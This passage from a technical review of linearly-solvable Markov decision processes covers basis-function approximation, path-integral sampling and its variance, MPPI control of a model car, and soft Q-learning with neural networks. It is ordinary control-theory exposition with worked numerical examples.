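where the sum runs over a and x'. It stays linear with discounting. But it contains no trace of the controller, because the adversary's best reply exactly cancels the controller's shift. The value v is the cost of following the default policy forever. The controller's own law,

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp( -Σ p(x'|x,a) v(x') ),

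can still be used when there is no adversary. It amounts to one round of policy iteration, starting from the default policy and with a softened choice of action.

The law handles chance correctly. When a boarding attempt costs 3, the ferry costs 7 and the bridge 5, and the traveller takes the ferry 12% of the time, compared with 58% under Todorov's embedding. The law does worse when a good outcome depends on good choices later. Suppose the agent can pay 4 or enter a room with two doors, one free and one costing 10. Once inside, the agent would choose the free door almost every time. But the default policy opens either door with equal probability, so the room has an expected cost of 5 under that policy, and the agent enters it only 27% of the time.

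On a car-on-a-hill problem with a 400-by-400 grid, the game and the LMDP gave similar control laws, and each took about 1.5 seconds to solve. Dvijotham and Todorov also adjusted the game's cost function so that it reproduced the LMDP's law exactly. Because that adjustment starts from the LMDP's solution, it shows that the game can represent the law but doesn't provide a faster way to compute it.

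### Correcting for chance by iteration

In *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues keep the tilted matrix and correct for its optimism. They look for a problem with different transition probabilities and rewards whose optimistic solution is the optimal policy for the original problem.

The optimistic agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(V(x')/λ). The altered problem therefore starts from pessimistic odds,

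p_b(x'|x,a) ∝ p(x'|x,a) exp(-V(x')/λ),

so that the agent's reweighting restores the true ones. The agent pays λKL(p‖p_b) for doing this, and the altered reward refunds that amount.

The gamble from the previous section, with equal chances of 0 and -10, shows the cancellation. At λ = 1, the altered odds of the good outcome are about 1 in 22,000. The optimistic formula then gives -9.31, and adding the refund of 4.31 gives -5, the true average.

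In a longer problem, V is unknown at the start, so the algorithm first solves the unaltered problem. It uses the resulting V to set the odds and refunds, finds the new eigenvector, and repeats until the agent's preferred dynamics match the true ones to within a KL divergence of 10⁻⁶ for every state and action.

In one test, an agent walks near a cliff in a wind that blows it left with probability 0.35 and down with probability 0.35. Each step costs 1 and each fall costs 5. The correction stops the policy from underestimating how often the agent will fall. In another maze, the method's solution matched those from value iteration and policy iteration. After the researchers changed the dynamics by disabling the "up" action, the method found a policy that used the wind to reach the goal.

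This correction removes the restriction to deterministic outcomes, and the policy is exact if the iteration converges. Arriojas and colleagues have evidence of convergence from their tests but no proof. Each round needs a full eigenvector computation, so the method loses the advantage of solving the linear equation only once. A sweep of the repaired soft Bellman equation, which solves the same problem, takes about as much computation as one multiplication by the tilted matrix.

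## Basis functions for large state spaces, 2009 to 2015

A grid with k points for each of m variables, like the one for the car on a hill, has k^m states. At 200 points per variable, one pendulum needs 40,000 states and two joined pendulums need 1.6 billion. Linearity does not prevent this growth, because the linear system has one unknown per state. Between 2009 and 2015, Todorov and others tried to replace the table of values with a weighted sum of at most a few thousand functions.

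### A small equation for the weights

Choose K functions f₁ to f_K of the state, known as basis functions, and write z(x) ≈ Σ w_i f_i(x). The average over passive next states is linear, so G[z](x) = Σ w_i G[f_i](x). Usually no choice of weights satisfies the linear Bellman equation at every state, so the method imposes it only at N chosen states x₁ to x_N, the collocation states. In the average-cost form, where z is an eigenvector, this gives

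exp(-c) F w = A w, with F_ni = f_i(x_n) and A_ni = exp(-q(x_n)) G[f_i](x_n).

F and A have N rows and K columns, regardless of how many states the problem has. If N = K, the weights come from a small eigenvalue problem, and if N > K, they come from a least-squares fit. In a problem with a goal, the same steps give a small linear system.

Approximating z with basis functions can give zero or negative values, as the three-state corridor shows. A straight line over states 1 to 3 has two weights, which can be found by imposing the equation at states 2 and 3. The equation at state 2 is 2e·z(2) = z(1) + z(3). On a straight line the right side equals 2z(2), so z(2) must be 0. The equation at state 3 then gives z(3) = 0.184, close to the true 0.191. But the same line gives z(1) = -0.184, so v = -log z is infinite at state 2 and undefined at state 1.

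### Gaussian bumps

In 2009 Todorov, in *Eigenfunction approximation methods for linearly-solvable optimal control problems*, used Gaussian bumps as basis functions. Each entry of A contains an average over next states, which is an integral when the states are continuous. Over a short time step the passive dynamics are also Gaussian, and the integral then has a formula. In one dimension, if the next state has mean μ and variance τ², the average of the bump exp(-½s(x-m)²) is

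exp( -½s(μ-m)² / (1+sτ²) ) / √(1+sτ²),

which is a lower and wider bump. Far from all the bumps, v grows roughly as the square of the distance, so the control law pushes the state back towards them.

An ordinary eigenvalue routine can find the weights, but some may be negative, and heavily overlapping bumps make F hard to invert accurately. Todorov therefore used the routine's result only as a starting point. He then minimised the squared error in exp(-c)Fw = Aw while keeping every weight nonnegative, so that z stayed positive, and holding the sum of z over the collocation states fixed, to exclude the solution z = 0.

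To manage with fewer bumps, he let them move and change shape using the Levenberg–Marquardt method. If r is the list of errors at the collocation states and J holds their derivatives with respect to the bumps' centres and widths θ, each step is

Δθ = -(JᵀJ + γI)⁻¹ Jᵀr.

When γ is small, the step goes to the minimum of a local quadratic model of the error, and when γ is large, it is a short step downhill. If a step reduces the error, the method keeps it and lowers γ. Otherwise it raises γ and tries again.

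Todorov tested the bump-shaped basis functions on two problems, each with two state variables and one control. In the first, a pendulum had to swing at constant speed between two walls. In the second, a car on a hill had to keep passing through two points at set speeds. He measured the average cost of each control law over 5,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Number of weights | Cost, pendulum | Cost, car |
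|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 40,000 | 7.48 | 4.63 |
| Fixed bumps | 400 | 7.50 | 4.64 |
| Fixed bumps, continuous-time equation | 400 | 7.97 | 4.66 |
| Adaptive bumps | 40 | 7.51 | 4.66 |
| Adaptive bumps, equation imposed only near the optimal path | 40 | 7.53 | 4.68 |

With 40 basis functions, the controller's cost was less than 1% higher than with the grid, which needed a thousand times as many weights. But the basis functions saved no time, because adapting them took about 10 seconds, while finding the eigenvector on the grid took 2 seconds for one problem and 8 for the other. The answer was sensitive to the basis functions' positions, and random positions gave results unrelated to the correct one. For the last row, Todorov took the collocation states from runs of the grid's optimal controller, so that test required already having the solution.

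The continuous-time equation did badly on the pendulum, probably because the optimal controller uses the walls to stop the swing. A differential equation for smooth random motion cannot describe a collision, but a discrete-time model can, simply by using different next-state probabilities at the wall.

Every eigenvector satisfies the equation, not only the one with the largest eigenvalue, so a search that minimises error can settle on the wrong one. In the task of balancing the pendulum upright, the search converged to something close to the second eigenvector. Only the principal eigenvector is positive everywhere in the exact problem, so the constraint on the weights should rule out the others, but Todorov could guarantee little once z was only approximate. Repeated substitution gave a more plausible answer on this task, although on the first two problems it tended to find good solutions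 and then move away from them.

### Making the small problem an LMDP

Mingyuan Zhong, then Todorov's doctoral student, worked with him on two schemes that avoid these faults. Both reduce the problem to exp(-c) w = QPw, where Q is a diagonal matrix of the factors exp(-q) and P has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1. The reduced problem is itself an LMDP with one state per basis function, so repeated multiplication by QP from a positive start keeps z positive and leads to the principal eigenvector.

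In the corridor, a simple scheme of this kind stores z only at states 1 and 3 and sets z(2) to their average. The solution for states 1, 2 and 3 is 0.026, 0.116 and 0.205, all positive. The corresponding costs-to-go are 3.65, 2.16 and 1.58, compared with the true 4.80, 3.31 and 1.66. They are too low for the same reason as in the ferry example. In the small LMDP, a move to state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and the agent can change these probabilities by incurring a control cost. The control is also too weak, moving right from state 2 with probability 0.89 instead of 0.96.

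*Moving least-squares approximations for linearly-solvable stochastic optimal control problems* (Zhong and Todorov, 2011) builds such functions by local fitting. To estimate z at a state x, the method takes the nearest stored states, or nodes, and fits a plane to their values. Closer nodes count for more, and the plane must pass through the value at the nearest one. The estimate is a weighted sum of the node values, and these weights, as functions of x, are the basis functions. The method sets any negative weight to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Each function equals 1 at its own node and 0 at the others, so F is the identity matrix and needs no inversion.

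The integral of these functions over next states has no closed form, so Zhong and Todorov used cubature, which approximates an integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. Their preferred formula needs 2n² + 1 points for n controls, or 99 for seven. When n is more than 4, some of the weights are negative, so P can have negative entries and z is no longer automatically guaranteed to be positive.

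The method places nodes automatically by solving the problem, simulating the resulting control law, and adding nodes at the states the simulation visits, unless they are too close to existing nodes. On the car problem, 189 nodes gave control laws similar to those from a grid of 22,801 states, in 0.09 seconds instead of an hour. Building the grid's matrix took most of that hour, and Todorov's eigenvector computation on a larger grid had taken only seconds, so the speedup reflects the code more than the method.

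The larger test used up to seven masses on springs. Each mass had to oscillate with a set energy, a quarter of a cycle ahead of the next. The seven-mass problem has 14 state variables, a position and a velocity for each mass. The method solved it with 2,912 nodes, fewer than the 16,384 points of a grid with only two points per variable. It took between 400 and 4,000 seconds. Gaussian bumps with nodes added the same way failed with more than four masses, and bumps adapted by gradient descent failed with more than five.

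The second scheme, which Zhong and Todorov, in *Aggregation Methods for Lineary-solvable Markov Decision Process*, describe, approximates the problem instead of the function. It replaces the state space with clusters. Cluster i has a Gaussian distribution d_i(x) over states, and φ_j(x) is the degree to which state x belongs to cluster j. The passive probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j is

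P(j|i) = ∫∫ d_i(x) p(x'|x) φ_j(x') dx dx'.

The transition probabilities from cluster i describe drawing a state from that cluster's distribution d_i, taking one passive step and assigning the resulting state to a cluster. The cluster's factor exp(-q) is the average of exp(-q) over d_i. The double integral again needs cubature, this time with 2(m + n) + 1 points for m state variables and n controls. The problem with seven masses used 399 clusters and took 4 seconds, but this time is not directly comparable with the earlier one because this program was multithreaded C and the earlier program was partly MATLAB.

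| Scheme | Positive z | Principal eigenvector | Integral over next states | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bumps, eigenvalue routine | Not guaranteed | Yes | Formula | F can be nearly singular |
| Gaussian bumps, no negative weights | Yes | Can converge to another | Formula | Repeated optimisation, many shape parameters |
| Moving least squares | Yes, if P has no negative entries | Yes | Cubature | Slow to build, z not smooth |
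| Aggregation | Yes | Yes | Cubature over two states | Value too smooth, control too weak |

The spring problem is easy for its size. The masses do not affect each other physically, and each oscillates without any control. The optimal motion is a single closed curve, so the nodes need to cover only the neighbourhood of a curve in 14 dimensions. For moving least squares, Zhong and Todorov also placed some of the first nodes near that curve.

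### Failure in four dimensions

Zhong (2013), in *Value Function Approximation Methods for Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Process*, reports that none of the methods could control the acrobot, a problem with only four state variables. The acrobot is a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint, and it has to swing up and balance. The methods also failed to control a pole hinged on a moving cart. Both machines seemed to move at random, though they sometimes reached the upright position. Adding a standard linear controller near the top was enough to control the cart and pole, but not the acrobot.

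To find the cause, Zhong used a problem with one position, one velocity and a quadratic cost, for which the exact v is known. Zhong gave the approximation the exact values at the nodes, so all the error came from its shape between them. With moving least squares on an 11-by-11 grid, the approximate v looked close to the true one, but the resulting control law could not bring an unstable system to rest, while the one from a 101-by-101 grid could. The 11-by-11 grid was enough when the passive system was not unstable.

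The optimal control depends on the slope of v, and a function can be close to v everywhere but have the wrong slope. Such errors do little harm in a stable system but are amplified in an unstable one. Using more basis functions does not always help. Rescaled Gaussian bumps on an 11-by-11 grid stabilised the unstable system, but 21 by 11 bumps with poorly matched widths did not, and neither did 200 bumps at random positions.

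The exact v in this test is a quadratic with three coefficients. A method that needs z to be linear in its weights cannot use these coefficients as its weights, because z is a Gaussian that depends on them nonlinearly. Zhong lists this restriction on the choice of functions as one of the limits of working with z. Approximating v with a weighted sum instead gave similar controllers but took much more computation.

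Combining aggregation with model predictive control did work on the acrobot. Model predictive control plans a short way ahead from the current state, applies the first control and then plans again. Zhong used the aggregation solution to supply both the cost at the end of the plan and a first guess at the controls. The planner then needed to look only 800 milliseconds ahead instead of 1,500 to swing up and balance the acrobot. Using the solution only for the final cost made the results worse, and using it only for the first guess helped little. Using it for both raised the success rate but did not generally lower the total cost. The solution used about 10,000 basis functions on a regular grid, or ten per variable, although the scheme was meant to replace the grid. Placing the functions off a grid hardly improved the planner.

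### Fitting the policy

In 2010 Todorov, in *Policy gradients in linearly-solvable MDPs*, set the linear equation aside and kept the formula for the optimal law. A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters and moves them in the direction that lowers the average cost. The optimal law suggests the form

π(x'|x) = p(x'|x) exp( -Σ w_i f_i(x') ) / N(x),

where N(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weighted sum now approximates v instead of z, and the exponential is positive whatever the weights, so the positivity problem disappears.

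The natural gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities, is w - r if Σ r_i f_i approximates the cost-to-go of the current policy in a suitable way. In the repeated coin toss, with a single feature that is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, r = 1 because heads costs 1 more than tails under any policy. One full step from the fair coin, where w = 0, gives w = 1 and the optimal probability of heads, 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

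Todorov derived a linear system for the coefficients r that makes the gradient exact. An ordinary least-squares fit to the cost-to-go gives the wrong r. The corresponding method for an ordinary MDP has to estimate a value for every state and action, but Todorov's method needs values only for states. *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients* (Todorov, 2025) later showed that random and deterministic policies have the same gradient when the control noise is Gaussian and control costs are quadratic.

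On a 2,601-state version of the pendulum problem, the 2010 method used 25 Gaussian bumps and converged in about ten evaluations of the cost and its gradient. Its policy had a lower cost than the one from the best least-squares fit of the same bumps to the exact v, so, as in Zhong's unstable system, a closer approximation of v did not mean better control. Todorov suggested solving the linear equation approximately and starting the policy gradient from the result. The method still needs a model of the passive dynamics, as Z-learning does when it acts.

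None of these schemes has a proven bound on how much worse its policy is than the best available. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2015) prove one for average-cost and total-cost problems in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems with KL Control Cost*. They search a family of policies with few parameters and prove that the KL cost makes the search a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The linear equation makes this plausible, because if z is a weighted sum of features, the error at each state is linear in the weights and its absolute value is therefore convex. This argument fails for the ordinary Bellman equation, which contains a minimum over actions.

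They solve the convex problem approximately with a stochastic subgradient method, which takes many small steps based on random samples. The resulting policy is guaranteed to perform close to the best in the family, but a poor set of features can still give a poor policy, and finding good features was the hard part on the acrobot. They apply the method to crowd labelling, where the controller decides how to spend a limited budget on paid workers' labels.

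## Estimating the solution by sampling paths, 2005 to 2026

The methods so far represent the solution over the whole state space, using a table, clusters or basis functions. A controller in state x needs the solution only at x, and because the Bellman equation is linear, simulated paths that start from x can be used to estimate it.

### From one step to a whole path

The linear Bellman equation, z(x) = exp(-q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x'), makes z(x) an average over the next state. The same equation holds at x', so an average over the state after that can replace z(x'). Each substitution adds one more state cost to the exponent. Continuing until the path reaches the goal gives the path-integral form,

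z(x) = E[ exp(-S) ],

where S is the total state cost of a path that starts at x and follows the passive dynamics. At temperature λ, S/λ replaces S.

To estimate z(x), a program simulates n such paths, computes exp(-S) for each and takes the average. Minus the logarithm of the average estimates the optimal cost-to-go. The paths follow the passive dynamics, so the program never chooses between actions. It estimates z only at x, so it needs just a running total, with no table or fitted function. The work depends on the number and length of the paths, not on the number of states. In an ordinary MDP, the average cost of simulated paths is the cost of the policy that generated them, so finding the optimum still requires comparing policies.

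The same paths can also be used to estimate the optimal policy. The fraction of the total weight on paths whose first step leads to x' estimates u*(x'|x), the optimal probability of moving from x to x'. From state 3 of the corridor, the path that steps straight to the goal contributes ½exp(-1) = 0.184 to a total of 0.191, so the optimal probability of moving right is 0.96.

Kappen used this form in 2005 to solve continuous problems by sampling, and Todorov extended it in 2009 to discrete problems, where the noise need not be Gaussian.

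### How many paths it takes

The variance of exp(-S) is E[exp(-2S)] - E[exp(-S)]². Dividing by z(x)² gives the relative variance of a single path,

E[exp(-2S)] / E[exp(-S)]² - 1,

and averaging n independent paths divides it by n. The numerator is the desirability in the same problem with every state cost doubled, so a second linear solve gives it exactly. In the corridor the relative variance is 0.87 one step from the goal, 2.45 at two steps and 3.93 at three. A relative error of 10% in z, which is an error of about 0.1 in v, therefore takes roughly 90, 250 and 390 paths.

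In a much longer corridor, each additional step from the goal multiplies the ratio in the formula by about 1.87. Reaching 10% accuracy takes about 52,000 paths from ten steps away and 28 million from twenty. The average depends mostly on paths that go almost straight to the goal, which a random walk rarely does. A sample that misses those paths overestimates the cost-to-go, and the error can't be detected from the sample itself. For a corridor of this size, the table is far better.

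Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on the cheapest paths. In the three-state corridor this does limited harm, because the direct walk from state 1 has probability 1/8 and the relative variance rises only from 3.93 towards 7. Problems with a wide spread of path costs are much worse. If the costs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the relative variance is

exp(σ²/λ²) - 1.

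With σ = 1, the relative variance is 1.7 at λ = 1, 54 at λ = ½ and 8.9 million at λ = ¼. If each step adds an independent random amount to the cost, σ² grows in proportion to the horizon, so the relative variance grows exponentially.

### Sampling with a controller

The paths do not have to follow the passive dynamics. Importance sampling draws them from some controlled process u and corrects the weights, averaging

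exp(-S) Π p(x'|x) / u(x'|x),

where the product runs over the steps of the path. The expected value is still z(x), provided that u can take every path that p can. In the corridor, a sampler that moves right with probability 0.8 in every state reduces the relative variance from state 1 to 0.36, so 36 paths do the work of 390.

The optimal controller reduces it to zero. Combining the optimal law with the linear Bellman equation gives

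p(x'|x) / u*(x'|x) = exp(q(x)) z(x) / z(x').

When paths are sampled from the optimal policy, the ratio of passive to optimal probability for a step from x to x' is exp(q(x)) z(x)/z(x'), where q is the state cost. Multiplying these ratios along a path cancels every z except those at the start and the goal. Since z at the goal is 1, the product is exp(S) times z at the start, where S is the path's total state cost. Multiplying by exp(-S) leaves z at the start, so a single path of any length gives the exact answer. Greedy Z-learning uses the same cancellation for a single step.

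A sampler can also move right too often. The optimal probabilities of moving right are 0.82, 0.96 and 0.96, but a sampler that uses 0.97 everywhere has infinite variance. Each time it stays in state 1, which happens with probability 0.03, the weight grows by a factor of 6.1, and 0.03 × 6.1² is more than 1. A sampler that always moves right has zero variance but returns 0.0062 instead of the correct 0.0082, because it never takes the slower paths.

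Thijssen and Kappen (2014), in *Path integral control and state-dependent feedback*, proved the continuous-time version. They measure a sampler by its fraction of effective samples, 1/(1 + relative variance). In the corridor from state 1, this fraction is 20% for the random walk and 74% for the 0.8 sampler. They show that if the squared distance between the sampling control and the optimal control never exceeds ε/T over a horizon T, the fraction is greater than 1 - ε.

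Zero variance requires the controller that the sampling is meant to find, so practical methods work in rounds. Each round estimates a better controller and uses it to draw the next set of paths. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* explains that this works because better samplers are better controllers. The best sampler depends on the state, however, so finding it again means estimating a function over the state space. Thijssen and Kappen fit this function with basis functions, using a single set of paths for all future times. An error in this function is less harmful than an error in a fitted z, because it makes the estimate noisier but the weights still correct for it on average.

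### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), used in robotics, is a sampling version of the model predictive control that Zhong applied to the acrobot. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces MPPI back to Kappen's 2005 work through methods for robot learning.

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a 22-kilogram model car, a fifth the size of a real one, around a dirt track. The controller keeps a plan, which is a sequence of steering and throttle inputs for the next few seconds. In every cycle it adds random noise to the plan to make many variants and simulates each from the car's current state. Variant k, with cost S_k, receives a weight proportional to

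exp( -(S_k - S_min)/λ ),

where S_min is the lowest cost in the sample. The new plan is the weighted average of the variants, smoothed to remove jitter. The car executes the first input, and the rest of the plan, moved forward by one step, is the starting point for the next cycle.

Simulating 1,200 variants of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes 4.8 million evaluations of the car's dynamics per second, which a graphics processor on the car runs in parallel. Only the ratios of the weights matter, and subtracting S_min from every cost leaves them unchanged while avoiding the underflow that limits tables of z. The weights still depend on the temperature λ. If three variants cost 10, 11 and 14, the best gets 72% of the weight at λ = 1, 39% at λ = 10 and practically all of it at λ = 0.1.

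MPPI is importance sampling with the previous plan as the controller, so S_k also includes a correction for sampling around that plan. The plan is a fixed list of inputs that does not react to the state, which is a problem when there are two good routes. In Kappen's example, a particle approaches a wall with two slits. The optimal first push is the average over paths through both slits. The later pushes in the plan are also averages, but they steer the particle toward the wall between the slits. Replanning corrects this as long as some sampled variants of the plan still pass through a slit.

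Williams and colleagues tested the controller over more than 1,700 laps, or about 100 kilometres. They kept the exponential weighting and relaxed much of the rest of the theory:

- The continuous-time theory requires the controls to enter the dynamics linearly, which excludes cars. Williams and colleagues put the noise on the inputs and derive the weights from the KL divergence between distributions over input sequences, so the dynamics can be any function. Theirs came from 30 minutes of human driving.
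- Inputs have limits, such as the maximum steering angle. The simulation simply clips them.
- In the theory, lowering the temperature also makes control cheaper. They separate the two by measuring effort partly from zero and partly from the current plan. The passive dynamics then change with every cycle.
- A strong disturbance can make the old plan useless as a sampler. Slightly fewer than 1% of the variants therefore ignore it and start from zero input.

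The required match between noise and control cost is harder to drop. Two motors might have equal effort costs but noise variances of 1 and 0.01, while the theory needs one λ for both. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* describes the two usual ways out. An engineer can multiply the second motor's effort cost by 100, which makes the controller use it too little, or pretend that its noise variance is 1, which makes the controller too cautious. Any compromise between the two also works, such as a variance of 0.1 and a cost ten times as high. Each of these choices makes the problem harder than the real one, so its cost is an upper bound on the real cost. The 2026 method searches the compromises for the lowest bound, reweighting one set of paths instead of drawing new ones. In a test on a linear system with quadratic costs, it tracked the best compromise.

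The noise must also still act where the controls do, as the original paper, *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), acknowledges.

The basic loop is still in use, for instance in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Recent work on legged robots mostly tries to improve the sampling. Independent noise on every joint at every instant rarely produces a step, so *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) compares it with sampling a few points and joining them with smooth curves. *RGB* (2026) controls a humanoid by sampling around the output of a learned policy. Faster processors make it possible to sample more paths, but according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), they cannot make up for an inaccurate model, poor coverage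 by the samples or delays in execution.

### Replacing the end of the path

A path does not have to run to the end if the value of the state where it stops is known. Liao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Path Integral Value Matching for Linear Quadratic Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this in continuous time. Over a short stretch from time t to time s, the path-integral form becomes

exp(-V(x,t)) = E[ exp( -cost from t to s - V(x',s) ) ],

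where x' is the state at time s and V is the cost-to-go. This is the linear Bellman equation for a stretch of time. A neural network represents V. Training repeatedly simulates a few short branches from a state, computes the right-hand side with the network's own value at the end of each branch, and moves the network's value at the start towards minus the logarithm of the result.

Liao and colleagues prove that the variance of a full path is the variance from the short stretch plus a remainder from everything after it, and the recursion removes the remainder if V is correct. From state 1 of the corridor, the first step accounts for only 0.40 of the relative variance of 3.93. But errors in the network now enter its own training targets. With finitely many branches, the logarithm also makes the targets slightly too high on average.

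The branches follow the current best control and carry importance weights. If the squared error of that control is at most κ, the relative variance over an interval of length s - t is at most exp(κ(s - t)) - 1. For κ = 4, the bound is about 54 over a full horizon of length 1 and 0.49 over a tenth of it.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with seven others that train a control policy directly, on problems with known solutions. On the hardest of three problems with a single optimum, its control error was 0.00078. The best of the other methods had an error of 0.00453, and four failed outright, with errors of 1.47. The method took 7 milliseconds, apparently per training step, while the others took 21 to 194. Liao and colleagues claim a speedup of 10 to 20 times, but the times on that problem imply a speedup of about three over most of the other methods.

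On an easier problem, which was smooth and had an exact solution, Liao and colleagues raised the number of state variables from 10 to 200. Their method's error grew about fortyfold, from 0.00006 to 0.00256, although they say the method "effectively breaks the curse of dimensionality". The error of adjoint matching, a leading competitor, rose from 0.00026 to 0.090. The new method's advantage was largest on a 20-dimensional problem in which samples had to spread over several narrow peaks, where its error was 0.025, against 7.0 for adjoint matching. The new method must differentiate the network to obtain each control, which slows it down in use.

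### Quantum states

Villanueva (2026), in *Path integral control in the complex plane*, extends the path integral to quantum systems, whose states are made of complex numbers, and gives the exact condition for zero variance. Let P* be the distribution of passive paths reweighted by exp(-S). The expected cost of any control is then -log z plus the KL divergence between the paths it produces and P*. The cost can equal -log z only if some permitted control produces P*, and only then does every path give the same answer. Otherwise even the best control costs more than -log z. For the corridor agent whose moves go wrong a fifth of the time, sampling would give 4.80, but the agent cannot do better than 5.31.

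The quantum experiments use control pulses with heights fixed in advance, so the controls cannot react to noise and in general cannot produce P*. Villanueva chooses the pulses whose paths are closest to P*, which reduces to a weighted average like the one in MPPI.

The goal of the numerical test is to bring two quantum bits from the state 00 into an entangled state in the presence of noise, using four control fields with eight pulses each. After 40 rounds of 1,000 simulated trajectories, the fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect match with the target, was 0.971, compared with 0.490 without control. The test does not compare the method with any others.

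It also needed different weights from those the theory prescribes. The theory sets the temperature to 1, but the penalty for missing the target was 15,000 times the mismatch, so a trajectory with a mismatch 0.001 lower than another's would outweigh it by a factor of about 3 million. Villanueva raised the temperature to 300, which reduces that factor to 1.05 and keeps the weights from collapsing onto a single trajectory.

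### Noise in generative models

Some image generators turn a vector of random noise into a picture in a single pass. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the noise vector as the state of a control problem and steers it towards pictures with a high reward. The passive dynamics perturb the vector at random but keep its distribution Gaussian, because the generator takes Gaussian noise as input. The method, ZeNO, needs only the value of the reward for each picture, so it can use rewards that have no gradient, such as those computed by a program that counts objects.

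At every step, ZeNO tries 16 random perturbations. The path-integral formula would weight them by exp(reward/λ), which puts most of the weight on a few of them. Kim and colleagues replace the exponential with its first-order approximation, which weights each perturbation in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The approximation is accurate only when λ is large compared with the spread of rewards, but it still produced higher rewards than the exponential weights, and the gap widened as the number of perturbations rose.

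The main experiments ran 200 steps, or 3,200 images per result. The simplest alternative, best-of-N, draws the same number of independent noise vectors and keeps the best. On prompts that ask for a given number of objects, the generator DMD2 scored 0.163 without optimisation, 0.838 with best-of-N and 0.950 with ZeNO. On a protein generator, ZeNO raised the share of usable backbones from 14% to 32%, although the reward it optimised was also the measure of usability.

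Best-of-N scored higher than ZeNO on prompts that specify where objects should be, with 0.840 against 0.760 using DMD2 and 0.900 against 0.680 using another generator. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ZeNO's small steps, which make the result depend heavily on the initial noise.

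## Neural networks and the return to log space, 2016 to 2026

The deep methods that grew out of this theory mostly store values, and those that store exponentials have worked reliably only on small problems, even though a neural network can represent the desirability z as easily as the cost-to-go v. Networks also have no bumps to place or nodes to choose, so they appear to avoid the difficulty that made Zhong's basis functions fail on the acrobot.

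### Training without a linear solve

Deep Q-learning, which its inventors used in 2013 to play Atari video games, is the model for most of this work. A network takes a state, such as an image of the screen, and estimates Q for every action. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer, and training repeatedly draws random batches from it. For each step, the program computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted maximum of Q at the next state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. The Q values in the target come from an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes periodically.

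The same recipe works for z, with exp(-q(x)/λ) z(x') as the target, but the linearity of the Bellman equation does not make the network easier to train. With basis functions, z is linear in the weights, so imposing the equation at chosen states gives a small linear system. A network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so imposing the equation gives nonlinear equations in perhaps millions of unknowns, which no standard solver handles. The network is therefore trained by regression towards a target that changes each time the older copy is refreshed, and each refresh is roughly equivalent to one sweep of Z-iteration.

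Removing the maximum over actions also saves little computation. One pass through the Atari network takes millions of multiplications and gives the values of all the actions. Finding the largest of 18 values then takes 17 comparisons.

Most deep methods also discount, often with γ = 0.99, which turns the equation into z = M(z^γ). A network trained on z would therefore usually be solving a nonlinear equation.

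### Small errors near zero

Squared error in z is a poor measure of error in v. Suppose a network's estimate of z is too low by 0.005 in every state of the three-state corridor.

| State | Desirability z | Resulting error in v | Weight of a 10% error in z in the squared loss, relative to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (next to the goal) | 0.1907 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0366 | 0.15 | 1/27 |
| 1 | 0.0082 | 0.93 | 1/535 |

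A 10% error in z changes v by about 0.1 wherever it occurs, but far from the goal it adds almost nothing to the squared loss. In a longer corridor, the weight on a relative error falls by a factor of about 27 with every step, so an error ten steps away adds about nine trillion times less to the loss than the same relative error next to the goal. Training would fit z near the goal and barely change it elsewhere.

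Exponentiating the network's output keeps z positive, which solves the sign problem that basis functions had, but it doesn't change the weighting. The gradient contains the error in z multiplied by z, so it is still 535 times smaller at state 1 than at state 3.

Fitting v itself by squared error fails in a different way. At state 3 a passive step leads to the goal or to state 2 with equal probability, so one observed step gives a target for v of either 1 or 4.31. Minimising squared error gives their average, 2.65, but the true value is 1.66. Repeating this at every state produces costs of 12, 10 and 6, which are the costs of the uncontrolled random walk. This method loses the optimisation, which comes from averaging the exponentials before taking the logarithm.

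Averaging several sampled steps before taking the logarithm reduces the error but does not remove it. The expected estimate at state 3 is 2.16 with two samples and 1.71 with ten. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a noisy but unbiased estimate of z is too low on average, so the estimated cost is too high. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that the exponentiated estimate is unbiased for any number of samples, while the log-sum-exp estimate approaches the correct value only as the number of samples grows.

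Noise in the stored values has the opposite effect. The soft minimum at λ = 1 averages 9.78 for the two noisy estimates in the Q-learning example, whose ordinary minimum averages 9.5 instead of 10. Smoothing therefore reduces the optimism of Q-learning but does not eliminate it. Garg and colleagues prove that noise in Q inflates the soft value on average, and their bound on the inflation shrinks as the temperature rises.

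### Soft Q-learning

Computing the sum inside the logarithm exactly removes both problems with sampled targets. Soft Q-learning does this when there are few actions. It keeps the log-sum-exp and works with Q, using the equations from Levine's variational repair with a discount factor added.

The network outputs Q for every action, so the log-sum-exp can be computed without sampling. A single observed step is enough for the average over next states, because that average lies outside the logarithm and minimizing squared error recovers an average from single samples. A network trained on z would instead average the exponentials of V(x'), which is the optimistic formula that failed on the gamble.

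The equation can no longer be solved as a linear system. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) show that repeated substitution in the exact equation converges, as in ordinary value iteration. The policy still has an explicit formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(x,a)/λ).

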